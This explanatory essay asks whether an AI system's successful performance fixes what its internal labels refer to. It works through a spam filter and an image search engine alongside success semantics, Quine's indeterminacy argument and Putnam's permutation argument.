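# Does successful use of an AI system's internal representations settle what they refer to?

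## What does it mean for an internal label to refer, and for its use to succeed?

Reference is the relation between a sign and what it stands for. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and a red dot on a map may refer to the same city. Engineers and researchers often describe the internal states of AI systems this way. They say that a pattern of activity in a search engine's network represents dogs, or that a number inside a mail filter represents a message as spam. Their usual reason is that the system works. The search engine finds pictures of dogs and the filter puts spam in the junk folder, and it would be odd if the states responsible had nothing to do with dogs or spam.

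Referring to spam takes more than being related to it, though. Philosophers of mind and language have long asked whether good performance is enough to establish reference. AI systems provide unusually clean examples because an investigator can read every number inside them. Two such systems are enough for most purposes.

### A mail filter and an image search engine

A mail filter first turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest design, the bag of words, each number is the count of one word from a fixed vocabulary. According to the survey of earlier work in *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting email threats, filters have since moved from word counts to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Google network that turns each word into 256 numbers and gives a misspelt word numbers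 close to those of the correct spelling, which is useful because spammers misspell words on purpose.

The filter then computes a score from the vector. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, used logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the entries of the vector, the $w$'s are weights and $b$ is a constant. The sum gives the log-odds of spam, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated probability that the message is spam to the estimated probability that it is good. If $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the message goes to the junk folder. For example, a vocabulary might have three words, "winner", "unsubscribe" and "meeting", with invented weights of 2.0, 0.7 and −1.5 and a constant of −1.2. A message with one "winner" and one "unsubscribe" becomes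 (1, 1, 0) and scores 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82%. If the threshold is 2.2, or about 90%, the message stays in the inbox. Adding a second "winner" raises the score to 3.5, so the message goes to junk.

The weights come from training. Hotmail, then Microsoft's webmail service, polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day, sending each at most one of their own incoming messages and asking whether it was good or spam. Chang and colleagues searched for the weights that made those answers most probable.

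An image search engine works with embeddings, the vectors by which a network encodes a message, a word or an image. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a current Google model that embeds text and pictures alike. It cuts the input into tokens (small pieces, such as parts of words), passes them through a transformer that returns one vector per token, averages those vectors, and maps the average to a final list of 3,072 numbers. An engine that encodes pictures and queries separately can process its whole picture collection in advance. A search then reduces to finding the stored vectors nearest to the query's vector, as *MASCOT* (2026), a paper on text-to-image retrieval, explains. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

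$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. A query at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 to a picture at (4, 3) and 0 to a picture at (4, −3), so the engine lists the first picture above the second.

How do a caption and a photograph come to point the same way? Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gave the recipe that made this approach well known, under the name CLIP. They collected 400 million pictures from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. In each training step they took a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusted an image network and a text network so as to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the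 $N^2-N$ false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion pairings per step. Shanbhogue and colleagues used a relative of this method. Leaving aside their deliberately difficult false matches and a correction for duplicates, the penalty for query $q_i$ with true match $p_i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(q_i,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that controls how sharply the penalty reacts to small differences. The penalty shrinks as the true match pulls ahead of the other candidates in the batch. Dogs appear nowhere in the formula. Any property of the pictures that separates true pairs from false ones will bring the penalty down.

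### The vocabulary

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for researchers who study the insides of networks, recommends this distinction to clear up confusion over the word "feature". In an influential 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, for instance, "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, connected to other features by weights, and sometimes a part of the world, such as a dog's head.

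An internal label is a state inside a system that the system uses to sort or select items. The filter's label is a score above the threshold, and the search engine's is the vector it computes from the query "dog" and uses to pick out pictures. A label's referent is the thing, kind or property it stands for, and its extension is the set of all items it correctly applies to. If the filter's label refers to unsolicited bulk mail, its extension includes such messages that the filter will miss and others that nobody has sent yet.

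The extension must therefore differ from the set of messages in the junk folder, or the filter could never be wrong. Misrepresentation happens when a label occurs in a case to which it does not correctly apply, such as when a plumber's invoice scores 3.5 or the "dog" vector selects a wolf. Any account of what a label refers to must explain which occurrences are mistakes.

A gloss is the human word that engineers or researchers attach to an internal label, and it is easily confused with the label itself. A Hotmail volunteer who answers "spam" is using an English word, with whatever meaning that volunteer gives it. Training converts the answer to a 1, fits the weights to many such 1s and 0s, and produces a filter that computes scores. An engineer may later write "spam score" above a column on a dashboard, but renaming the column "class 1" would not change how the filter sorts messages. Changing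 the volunteers' answers would change the weights, so the word in the training data does shape the label, through the pattern of messages to which people applied it. Even so, the label need not mean what the volunteers meant. They might all have meant "junk I never asked for" while the weights came to track something that only tended to accompany such junk.

In the search engine, the string "dog" in a caption, the vector that the text network computes from it and a researcher's remark that "this direction is the dog direction" are three separate things. They are easier to confuse here because the word "dog" is itself an input. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch, so if they had replaced "dog" with the same nonsense string in every caption and every query, the rankings would presumably have been much the same. But no English speaker would think to interpret the resulting vector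 as "dog" without looking at the pictures.

Content can be derived or original. A road sign has derived content because it means "stop" only through people's use of it. A state has original content if it has that content independently of any interpreter, and human thoughts are the standard candidate. If the filter's score stands for spam only because engineers read it as spam, that content is derived. The score might also have original content that differs from the engineers' reading, or it might have no original content. Whether people supply all the reference that such labels have is disputed.

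### Ten thousand messages

An AI system uses an internal label successfully when it performs a task with that label to a stated standard. The standard matters as much as the performance. On MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the model of Shanbhogue and colleagues ranks the right photograph first for 62.9% of captions, where "right" means the photograph that the caption came with. Ranking another photograph first would count as a failure, even if it fitted the caption just as well.

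People disagree about the standard for classing mail as spam. Spamhaus, an organisation whose lists of bad senders many mail providers consult, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email and says the issue is "consent, not content". By this definition, a newsletter sent to people who subscribed is not spam, even if they find it dull. Many large providers instead go by "mail our users complain about", according to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. Complaints also affect filtering, since a high rate of spam reports from users can lead to more of a sender's messages being classed as spam, according to Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues*. Google asks senders to keep this rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

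Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages, of which 4,000 are unsolicited bulk mail. Recipients would report those same 4,000, and all of them came through a certain group of servers, which the filter can recognise because its vector includes the sender's address. The other 6,000 messages have none of these properties. The three candidate referents are therefore coextensive over this mail, meaning that they pick out the same messages. The filter sorts 9,800 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 98% whether the label refers to unsolicited bulk mail (the consent reading), mail that recipients would report (the complaint reading), or mail from those servers (the server reading).

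Then 200 newsletters arrive through ordinary servers. The recipients asked for them and never withdrew permission, but are now tired of them and report them as spam. The filter flags 150.

| What the label refers to | Correct among the first 10,000 | Correct among the 200 newsletters | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited bulk mail | 9,800 | 50 | 9,850 (96.6%) |
| Mail that recipients would report | 9,800 | 150 | 9,950 (97.5%) |
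| Mail from the group of servers | 9,800 | 50 | 9,850 (96.6%) |

The 150 flags are correct on the complaint reading but errors on the consent and server readings. We cannot assume that the right reading is the one that gives the filter the most correct answers, because the filter may misclassify newsletters. Newsletters share much of their vocabulary with unsolicited advertising, so a filter whose label refers to unsolicited bulk mail could be expected to make these mistakes. The filter's behaviour alone therefore does not settle which reading is right. Nor do the newsletters help us choose between the consent and server readings, which still agree about every message. To distinguish those two, someone would have to send unsolicited bulk mail through an ordinary server.

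The numbers in this example are invented, but such newsletters exist. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kolcz gave the name "gray mail" to messages that one could reasonably consider either spam or good. Chang and colleagues later measured how common it was among about 2.7 million Hotmail messages from April and May 2007. They grouped near-identical messages into campaigns and looked at how volunteer recipients had judged them. Campaigns that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam made up 8.1% of all the mail, and campaigns with any disagreement made up 21.2%. Some of that disagreement may come from volunteers' mistakes, and the measurements are old, but the amounts were not trivial. *Shades of Gray*, another study of gray mail, cites a Hotmail estimate that such mail caused 75% of all spam complaints in 2012.

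Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much a filter's success rate depends on which answers count as correct. They treated disagreements between recipients as noise and "cleaned" them by giving every message in a campaign the majority's verdict. Cleaning the training data improved the filter's results only slightly. Most of the gain came from cleaning the test data, which changed the answers the filter was scored against. They concluded that the apparent improvement was unfair to the outvoted recipients, who wanted different things, and proposed in effect to give each recipient a personal threshold. Two people could then receive the same text with the same content score and find it in different folders. If that is the right way to filter, then on the complaint reading the label refers to something closer to "mail that this recipient would report" than to "mail that recipients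 would report".

### What different fields call a representation

A computer scientist might reply that the filter's score represents all of these things, which is true in one common sense of "represents". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation and find three concepts in use.

The most permissive concept of representation is common in machine learning. Under this concept, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't a coincidence. A heart rate then represents excitement, and the filter's score represents missing consent, likely complaints and the group of servers all at once. But nothing then counts as a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a brain area that responds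 to faces and, they suppose, responds the same way to face-like electrical outlets. If representing is only carrying information, the area represents "face or outlet", so its response to an outlet isn't a mistake.

Neuroscientists often also require the information to be relevant to a task and in a format that later stages could use. A standard test is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the internal states. If the task is to recognise other people, an outlet that sets off the face response is an error again. But the investigator chooses the task, and Baker and colleagues concede that this concept offers no way to settle disputes about which task is the right one. For example, which of the filter's decisions count as errors depends on whether it is there to enforce consent or to spare people mail they dislike.

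Philosophers in particular, and some neuroscientists, reserve the word "representation" for states that the system uses, meaning that they affect what it does. Researchers who study the insides of large networks have also been moving towards this usage, by altering internal states and watching how the output changes. An email filter's score meets this condition because it determines which folder a message goes to. But a state's causal role doesn't settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, yet there is still debate over whether its states represent frog food or small moving objects.

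These differences affect how to read a published claim that a network "represents" something. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which concept they think with and which one they publish with. Some said they think with a more demanding concept than they publish with, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers publish weaker claims about representation than they have in mind. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that original content, which philosophers often take to be the mark of a mind, requires more than any of the three concepts provides.

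### Two senses of "establish"

Success could establish reference in either of two senses. It might make a label refer to spam, as a parliament's vote can make a bill law. Or it might only be evidence that the label refers to spam, as litmus paper turning red shows that a liquid is already acidic.

Suppose it is evidence. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made it more likely:

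$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Let $E$ be the filter's record on the first 10,000 messages, $H_1$ the consent reading and $H_2$ the complaint reading. If one expects a label to be right about 98% of the time whatever it refers to, both readings predict the record equally well, so the middle ratio is 1 and the record doesn't change their relative probability. It does count heavily against far-fetched alternatives such as "mail sent on a Tuesday". The newsletters are somewhat more informative. If the label were right 98% of the time on them too, the complaint reading would predict about 196 flags and the consent reading about 4. The filter flagged 150, which is closer to 196 but fits neither prediction. There is also little reason to expect the same accuracy on the newsletters. Most tests of mail filters use mail that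 resembles the training mail, according to *AURA*, and in one of the few studies that tried a filter on an unfamiliar collection, the share of spam it caught fell to 89.7%.

Suppose instead that success is what makes a label refer to one thing rather than another. Then two filters that succeed in exactly the same ways, in the same surroundings, cannot differ in what their labels refer to, and it makes no sense to worry that the record of success might be misleading. This is a much stronger claim, and it risks being circular. Saying that the filter sorted 9,800 messages correctly, meaning that its label applied to the right ones, already assumes an extension for the label, so this success cannot be what gave the label that extension. Anyone who holds that success settles reference therefore has to describe the success without mentioning what the label refers to, for example as a drop in complaints,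 a customer who stays with the provider, or an animal that gets fed. Theories that tie content to success try to do this.

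## Why might success be thought to settle reference?

Frank Ramsey sketched such a description in his contribution to the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). His example was a chicken that stops eating a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that avoiding them is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. This connects the chicken's behaviour with poison rather than with, say, the caterpillars' stripes, because if the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken misses a meal whether or not they are striped. In general, any actions that are useful exactly when p is the case might be called a belief that p.

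This account doesn't mention reference or correctness, yet it allows for mistakes. A chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars is behaving in a way that would be useful only if they were poisonous, so its belief is false. Ramsey thought this view might well be right for such simple beliefs, but he set them aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words.

In 1990, J. T. Whyte went further by applying the idea to beliefs of every kind and replacing usefulness with the fulfilment of desire. His theory is now known as success semantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) quotes his principle, which is roughly that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

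The words "any desire" matter because a person can act on the same belief for different ends. Someone who believes that a flask holds water may drink from it, empty it over a campfire or use it to rinse a cut. The results differ, but all three actions depend on the flask holding water. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) identify the truth condition with what stays the same across all the goals a person might pursue, including goals this person never has. A false belief can therefore be useful now and then without becoming true. A soldier's conviction that he won't be injured may help him fight, but it would also lead him to leave his armour at home.

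On this theory, content depends on the conditions under which actions would succeed, not on how often they do succeed. These conditions exist even for someone whose actions nearly always fail. A label in a filter that missorted half its mail could therefore refer to the same thing as a label in a filter that sorted 98% correctly.

### The explanatory argument

Suppose a driver follows a map to the right farmhouse. The natural explanation is that the lines on the map stand for roads and match their routes. If the lines stood for rivers, the driver's arrival would be a coincidence, and that would be much harder to believe if the same map got a hundred drivers to a hundred farmhouses. Similarly, when a search engine uses its "dog" vector successfully, it is hard to believe that the vector has nothing to do with dogs.

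So far, this makes success only evidence of reference. On Whyte's stronger principle, if a representation contributes to an action by making it work when a certain condition holds, then representing that condition consists in making this contribution, and there is no further fact about what the representation stands for that could turn out otherwise.

Deflationists, who think that calling a belief true adds nothing to stating it, have a standard reply to the claim that truth explains success. As Wrenn (2021) recounts in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, they rephrase each explanation without the word "true", for example: "She believed that there was water in the flask, so she drank from it, and there was water in the flask." On this view, according to Gamester (2017) in *Truth*, we need the word only to generalise over many such cases. Some critics answer that the rephrased explanations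 lose the generality of the originals. Success semantics does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because the rephrased explanation still includes the content of her belief, which Whyte was trying to account for.

Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a more awkward problem in 1996. If content is by definition whatever makes actions succeed, then explaining success by content looks like explaining why a sleeping pill works by its power to make people sleepy. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that success-linked theories still leave room for good explanations. That seems right for particular cases, since that the flask contains water is a fact about the flask, and it explains why drinking worked. But the explanation then consists of the water and the woman's disposition to drink, and it's less clear that we also need the claim that her state *means* water. The explanatory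 argument makes success semantics attractive, but it doesn't show that success conditions and content are the same thing.

### The circle between belief and desire

Whyte explained the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so he also needed an account of what fulfils a desire. The obvious account is a mirror image of the one for beliefs:

- A state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P.
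- A state is a desire for O if it tends to combine with beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.

Each clause uses what the other is supposed to explain. A woman who opens a fridge might want beer and believe there is beer inside, or want milk and believe there is milk inside. Both descriptions satisfy both clauses, and we can't decide between them by observing more of her behaviour if we can always adjust the belief and the desire together.

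D. H. Mellor, who defended a version of Ramsey's idea, was not worried by this. According to Rumfitt's *Tempered Pragmatism* (2016), Mellor thought belief, desire and action could be defined through one another as unproblematically as Newtonian force and mass. But physicists can measure an acceleration before they know either the force or the mass. Whyte looked for something comparable, a set of desires whose content we could establish without mentioning beliefs.

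He called these basic desires and used reinforcement to explain what they are for. A basic desire is for O if getting O would make the desire go away in a way that makes the agent more likely, when the desire returns, to repeat whatever led to O. The condition about repetition is needed because a desire can go away without being fulfilled. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives the example of sour milk, which may well end a desire for food but won't encourage anyone to drink more of it the next time they are hungry. Once we know what the basic desires are for, we can work out the content of the beliefs that combine with them, then the content of more complicated desires, and so on.

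### Real and imitation cherries

Whyte himself saw that reinforcement sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a woman wants to possess cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag without her noticing. She has what she wanted but doesn't know it, so nothing reinforces what she did to get them. Or suppose she wants to eat genuine cherries because she believes they are healthier, but can't tell them from imitations that taste the same. Eating the imitations removes her desire and makes her more likely to return to the same seller, so the reinforcement test wrongly implies that she wanted anything that tastes like a cherry.

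To avoid this result, Whyte said that a basic desire is for whatever would satisfy it and reinforce the behaviour under normal conditions. He explained "normal" by asking what would go on satisfying a person however much her perception improved. If she could taste the difference between real and imitation cherries, the imitations would stop satisfying her. "Normal" can't mean "usual", because imitation cherries might be the only ones sold. It also can't mean "such that only what the person wants reinforces her behaviour", because that would already assume what she wants.

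Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, since we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the person wants. We could avoid that assumption by defining an improvement as an ability to tell more things apart, but this definition is too broad. What the woman would do if she could perceive subatomic particles seems irrelevant to whether she wants cherries. A sharper sense of taste might also change what she wants. She may now be happy with cherries of any acidity and become fussy once she can taste small differences. To count only the relevant improvements that leave her desire unchanged, we would already have to know what the desire is for. So Hattiangadi's conclusion stands, though the circularity is less obvious than she suggested.

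A later proposal does without normal conditions and starts from simpler states called sensory inclinations, such as the urge to scratch, thirst, or a liking for a certain taste. Such an inclination is satisfied by an internal state of the agent, like the experience of a cherry-like taste. This avoids the problems with hidden and imitation cherries, because cherries in a handbag produce no taste and imitation cherries produce the taste that the inclination is for. Shojaeenejad (2017), in the thesis *Success Semantics*, likewise begins with "immediate desires", whose content doesn't depend on that of any other mental state, and builds up from them level by level.

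The first level up consists of simple representations of the outside world. One might be that the small red thing ahead will taste like a cherry, since that must be true for biting it to satisfy the inclination. This representation is false if the thing is a cherry tomato or a painted rock, but it is equally true of genuine cherries and good imitations. To care whether a cherry is genuine, the woman would have to represent one thing as causing another, and to represent experiences that feel alike as possibly having different causes. Defenders of sensory inclinations accept this. They avoid Whyte's circle, but they have not explained exactly how success would give her such representations, so his original question about genuine cherries remains unanswered.

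### Obstacles that nobody thought of

Even if we knew what everyone wanted, a true belief might not guarantee success, partly because actions depend on several beliefs at once. Someone who believes correctly that there are cookies in the cupboard, but wrongly that the cupboard is upstairs, won't find them. The standard answer, which Nanay compares to solving simultaneous equations, is that the belief about the cookies also contributes to many other actions, each time alongside different beliefs. Its content is what it adds to the conditions under which all these actions succeed.

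Robert Brandom raised a harder objection in 1994. Dokic and Engel illustrate it with a person who reaches for a glass without knowing that someone has glued it to the table. All her beliefs about the glass may be true, but she won't get her drink. The possibility of glue never occurred to her, and a list of such possibilities would be endless.

Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this reply fails on either reading of that belief. If people must have the belief in order to act, there may be no such belief, because not thinking that the glass is stuck is different from thinking that it isn't. People also often act when they think only that they have a chance of succeeding. If the belief is instead defined as whatever further belief would guarantee success, then it is trivial that true beliefs guarantee success.

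Mellor tried saying that a belief's truth is sufficient for success "in its circumstances". In his example, he goes to a pub because he wants cider and believes the pub is open. Rumfitt asks which circumstances these are. If they are just the ones in which an open pub means he gets his cider, the claim is again trivial. They could instead be the ones in which this belief and this desire are each necessary, and together sufficient, to make him go. But he might go in those circumstances and find the pub open with no cider left.

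Dokic and Engel defend the strong principle, on which true beliefs guarantee success. They argue that a person who intentionally lifts a glass is thereby in a position to know that nobody has glued it down. She believes this implicitly, even if she hadn't considered it beforehand, in the sense that her experience of lifting the glass would justify the belief if she formed it. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this argument applies only when she succeeds. Brandom's objection was about people who fail, and their experience gives them no reason to believe that the glass wasn't glued down. To save the principle, Dokic and Engel would have to show that these people had a false belief.

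González de Prado Salas argues that even if people did have beliefs ruling out every obstacle, we couldn't separate those beliefs from the one we are interested in. Take the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. If the pasta is rotten, cooking it in the water will fail, but using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C can still succeed. Comparing the two actions therefore removes "the pasta is fresh" from the belief's content. But very low air pressure would spoil both, and a third action might share some further obstacle with them. The actions a person is disposed to perform may not be varied enough to leave only "the water is boiling". The problem is worst for young children and animals, because they do fewer things with each representation.

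### Weaker links between truth and success

Success can also come from error. González de Prado Salas mentions a traveller who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte and Dokic and Engel reply that one action based on a false belief may succeed, but all the actions a belief could lead to will succeed only if the belief is true. If the traveller tells a friend with a working watch to come at five, the friend will miss the train. This is a good reply when a belief has many uses, but if two errors always occurred together and affected only one kind of action, no failed action would reveal them.

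Simon Blackburn weakened the principle to avoid the problem of obstacles. As González de Prado Salas presents his view, truth doesn't guarantee success, but an action that succeeds other than by accident does so partly because the world was as the agent represented it. Blackburn applied this directly to reference, holding that a sign refers to a thing if actions based on representations containing that sign typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. Neither the glued glass nor the traveller is then a counterexample, because the action with the glass failed and the traveller succeeded by accident.

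But many things contribute to any success. A bird catches an insect partly because of where the insect is and partly because the air is calm. Blackburn expected the referent to be what stays constant across different successful actions, but calm air may stay constant too. One could say that the insect's position explains the catch and the air is just background. González de Prado Salas replies that what counts as the explanation depends on who is asking, since someone studying the aerodynamics of flight would mention the air.

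Nanay weakens the principle in a different way and returns to Ramsey's narrower ambitions. He applies it only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately precede and guide an action, such as a representation of where an apple is and how wide to open one's hand. If C is the condition under which such a state is correct, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid C) > P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } C)$$

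and this must hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. The apple may still explode when touched, but reaching for it is more likely to work if the apple is where the agent represents it to be.

Nanay accepts that such content is coarse. Suppose Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. She would make the same movement whichever name she had in mind, so her pragmatic representation would be the same. It represents only the position, angle and distance of a face. Her other mental states have to represent whose face it is.

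González de Prado Salas argues that the content is too coarse even for a frog. When a frog in the Northern Hemisphere shoots its tongue at a fly, success is more likely if the fly is in the Northern Hemisphere than if it isn't, but nobody would say that the frog represents the fly as being in the Northern Hemisphere. He adds that success is also more likely if the fly is slightly to the right of where the frog aims than if it is anywhere else in the universe. This second example depends on how well frogs usually aim. If they usually aim well, a fly that isn't slightly to the right is probably dead centre, so being to the right makes success less likely. The hemisphere example doesn't have this weakness. Nanay also can't choose whichever condition raises the probability most, because "the fly is there and no gust of wind will deflect the tongue" raises it more than "the fly is there", so the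 absence of obstacles would again be part of the content.

### What could stand in for desire in a mail filter?

A mail filter has no desires, so to apply success semantics to it, we need something else to determine whether moving a message to the junk folder is a success or a failure.

One candidate for the measure of success is the loss function, the penalty that training reduces. In logistic regression, if the filter gives a message a probability $p$ of being spam, the penalty is $-\log p$ when the recorded answer is "spam" and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is "good". For a message given a probability of 82%, the penalty is about 0.20 if a volunteer called it spam and 1.71 if a volunteer called it good. A high score therefore succeeds when the volunteer answers "spam", even if the volunteer pressed the wrong button. Nobody computes the loss for ordinary mail after training, so for that mail the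 label would refer to messages that the recipient *would* call spam if asked.

Reward is another possible standard of success. Suppose the provider keeps adjusting the filter and deducts a point whenever a user rescues a message from the junk folder or reports one in the inbox. This is a form of reinforcement, so it resembles Whyte's basic desires. But by this standard, junking a message succeeds as long as nobody rescues it. If a friend's invitation sits unseen in the junk folder, the filter loses no points. Like the cherries in the handbag, the invitation doesn't affect reinforcement because nobody has noticed it.

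We could also judge success by people's aims, but these differ. A recipient may want to receive welcome mail and avoid fraudulent or boring mail. An organisation that shares Spamhaus's definition wants to stop bulk mail sent without consent. The table applies each standard to three messages that the filter has junked. The first is a fake bank notice sent in bulk, which the recipient mistakes for a real one and moves to the inbox. The second is the unseen invitation. The third is a newsletter that the recipient asked for but now finds tiresome and would call spam.

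| What stands in for desire | Fake bank notice | Unseen invitation | Tiresome newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (the recipient's answer if asked) | Error | Error | Correct |
| Reward (no rescue from the junk folder) | Error | Correct | Correct |
| The recipient's aims | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Stopping bulk mail sent without consent | Correct | Error | Error |

Each of the four rows gives the filter a label with a different extension, although the filter's behaviour is the same in all of them. Success semantics gives no reason to prefer one row to another, because it determines what a label refers to only once we have said what counts as getting what one wants.

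If we adopt the recipient's aims, however, the theory can rule out an interpretation that the filter's record can't. In the example of the 10,000 messages, all the spam came from one group of servers. The label can't refer to mail from those servers, because junking a welcome message from them would frustrate the recipient's aims. This holds even though no such message has arrived, because the theory concerns what would happen if one did.

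Nanay's version lacks this advantage. It suits the filter in other ways, since the flag directly causes the move to the junk folder. But if success means preventing a complaint, and the 200 newsletters are added to the 10,000 messages, then junking mail from the group of servers always succeeds, while junking other mail succeeds in 200 of 6,200 cases, or about 3%. Coming from those servers raises the probability of success from about 3% to 100%, so it qualifies as a possible content of the flag.

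The filter also uses its label for only one thing, which makes it an extreme case of the boiling water problem. Junking an unwelcome message spares the recipient only if the junk folder works and she doesn't browse through it. With a single kind of action, we have only one equation and cannot remove these conditions from the label's content. If the provider also used the label to warn senders or to decide which links to disable, we would have a few more equations. An embedding shared by several applications would give us even more.

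Success semantics can therefore distinguish referents about as finely as the desires it starts from, provided that the system uses its labels in enough different ways. If reinforcement determines the desires, the theory can't distinguish things that reinforce equally well, such as real and imitation cherries. To separate them, it must add an account of how an agent comes to represent the hidden causes of what it experiences. Pointing to the woman's belief that genuine cherries are healthier doesn't help, because that belief is already about genuine cherries. A simple mail filter represents no such causes, so if its label distinguishes real bank notices from perfect fakes, the distinction must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the aims of the people who use the filter or from a function it acquired through past successes.

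## Could the labels refer to something else and the system work just as well?

The consent, complaint and server readings of the filter's label differ on some possible message, even if nobody ever sends it. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine described rival readings that no case could separate. He imagined a linguist working on an untranslated language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" referred to either of these, speakers would use it on exactly the same occasions.

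Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" favours whole rabbits only if the word she translates as "same" does mean "same". If it means "part of the same rabbit as", the answer fits rabbit parts equally well. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

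The same goes for a search engine's "dog" vector. A photograph shows a dog exactly when it shows undetached dog parts, so the engine returns the same pictures on either reading. An engine that only ranks pictures also has nothing that works like the word "same", so it gives an interpreter even less evidence than the speaker does.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Quine's alternative referents are in the same place as the rabbit, but Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that alternative referents could be anywhere.

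Suppose a mail filter keeps a log of three messages, a, b and c, which arrived in that order, and that a and b are spam. Now apply the permutation π, which sends a to b, b to c and c to a, to everything the log's words refer to.

| Expression in the log | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | a | b |
| "b" | b | c |
| "c" | c | a |
| "is spam" | a, b | b, c |
| "arrived before" | (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) | (b, c), (b, a), (c, a) |

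On the permuted reading, "a is spam" is about message b, and it is true because "is spam" now applies to b. "c is spam" is about a, and it is still false because "is spam" no longer applies to a. "a arrived before c" is about b and a, and it is still true because "arrived before" now applies to the pair (b, a).

This works for any number of objects. Let $I$ be the ordinary interpretation and π a permutation, which means that it sends each object to exactly one object and reaches every object exactly once. Define a new interpretation $J$ by moving the referent of every name and every entry in the extension of every predicate along π. For a predicate $P$ and names $n_1, \dots, n_k$,

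$$(J(n_1), \dots, J(n_k)) \in J(P) \iff (I(n_1), \dots, I(n_k)) \in I(P)$$

because π never sends two different objects to the same place. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs too, because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Everything is spam" is true on $J$ exactly when it is true on $I$, because π reaches every object, and moving the values of variables along π extends this to more complicated uses of "every" and "some". Among predicates that apply to one object at a time, such as "is spam", only those that apply to everything or to nothing keep the same extension under every permutation.

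Putnam's argument also covers circumstances that never arise. With π held fixed, "a is spam" now means that π maps some spam message to b, which would be true exactly when a was spam. In success semantics, Whyte's principle assigns a whole belief the condition under which acting on it would succeed, and the permuted reading leaves that condition unchanged. So even if the principle worked perfectly, it would not determine what the parts of a belief refer to.

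### Deleting a message is not a sentence

The argument concerns sentences, but a filter also acts. Suppose it deletes message a. On the permuted reading, the name "a" in the filter's log refers to b, even though a arrived, caused the filter to write that name, and was then deleted. That is hard to accept, since the filter's links to its inputs and outputs all involve a, and deleting a was useful because a was spam, whatever b was like. On Blackburn's version of success semantics, a sign refers to the thing that helps to explain successful actions, so the name would also refer to a.

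Putnam replied that a constraint of this kind is "just more theory", because it has to be stated in a sentence, and we can reinterpret that sentence along with everything else. Suppose the constraint is "Each name refers to the message that caused the filter to write it". Ordinarily, "caused" relates a to "a", b to "b" and c to "c". If we replace each message with its image under π and keep the names fixed, it relates b to "a", c to "b" and a to "c". Each name is then paired with its permuted referent, so the constraint is true on the permuted reading.

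Causal theorists such as Michael Devitt replied that this misunderstands the constraint, and David Lewis agreed in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). The constraint is that a name must have the right causal connection to its referent, not just that the sentence "reference is causal" must be true under some interpretation. Message a caused the entry and message b didn't, and reinterpreting the word "caused" can't change that. Putnam thought this reply begged the question, since it assumes that the theorist's own word "caused" refers to causation.

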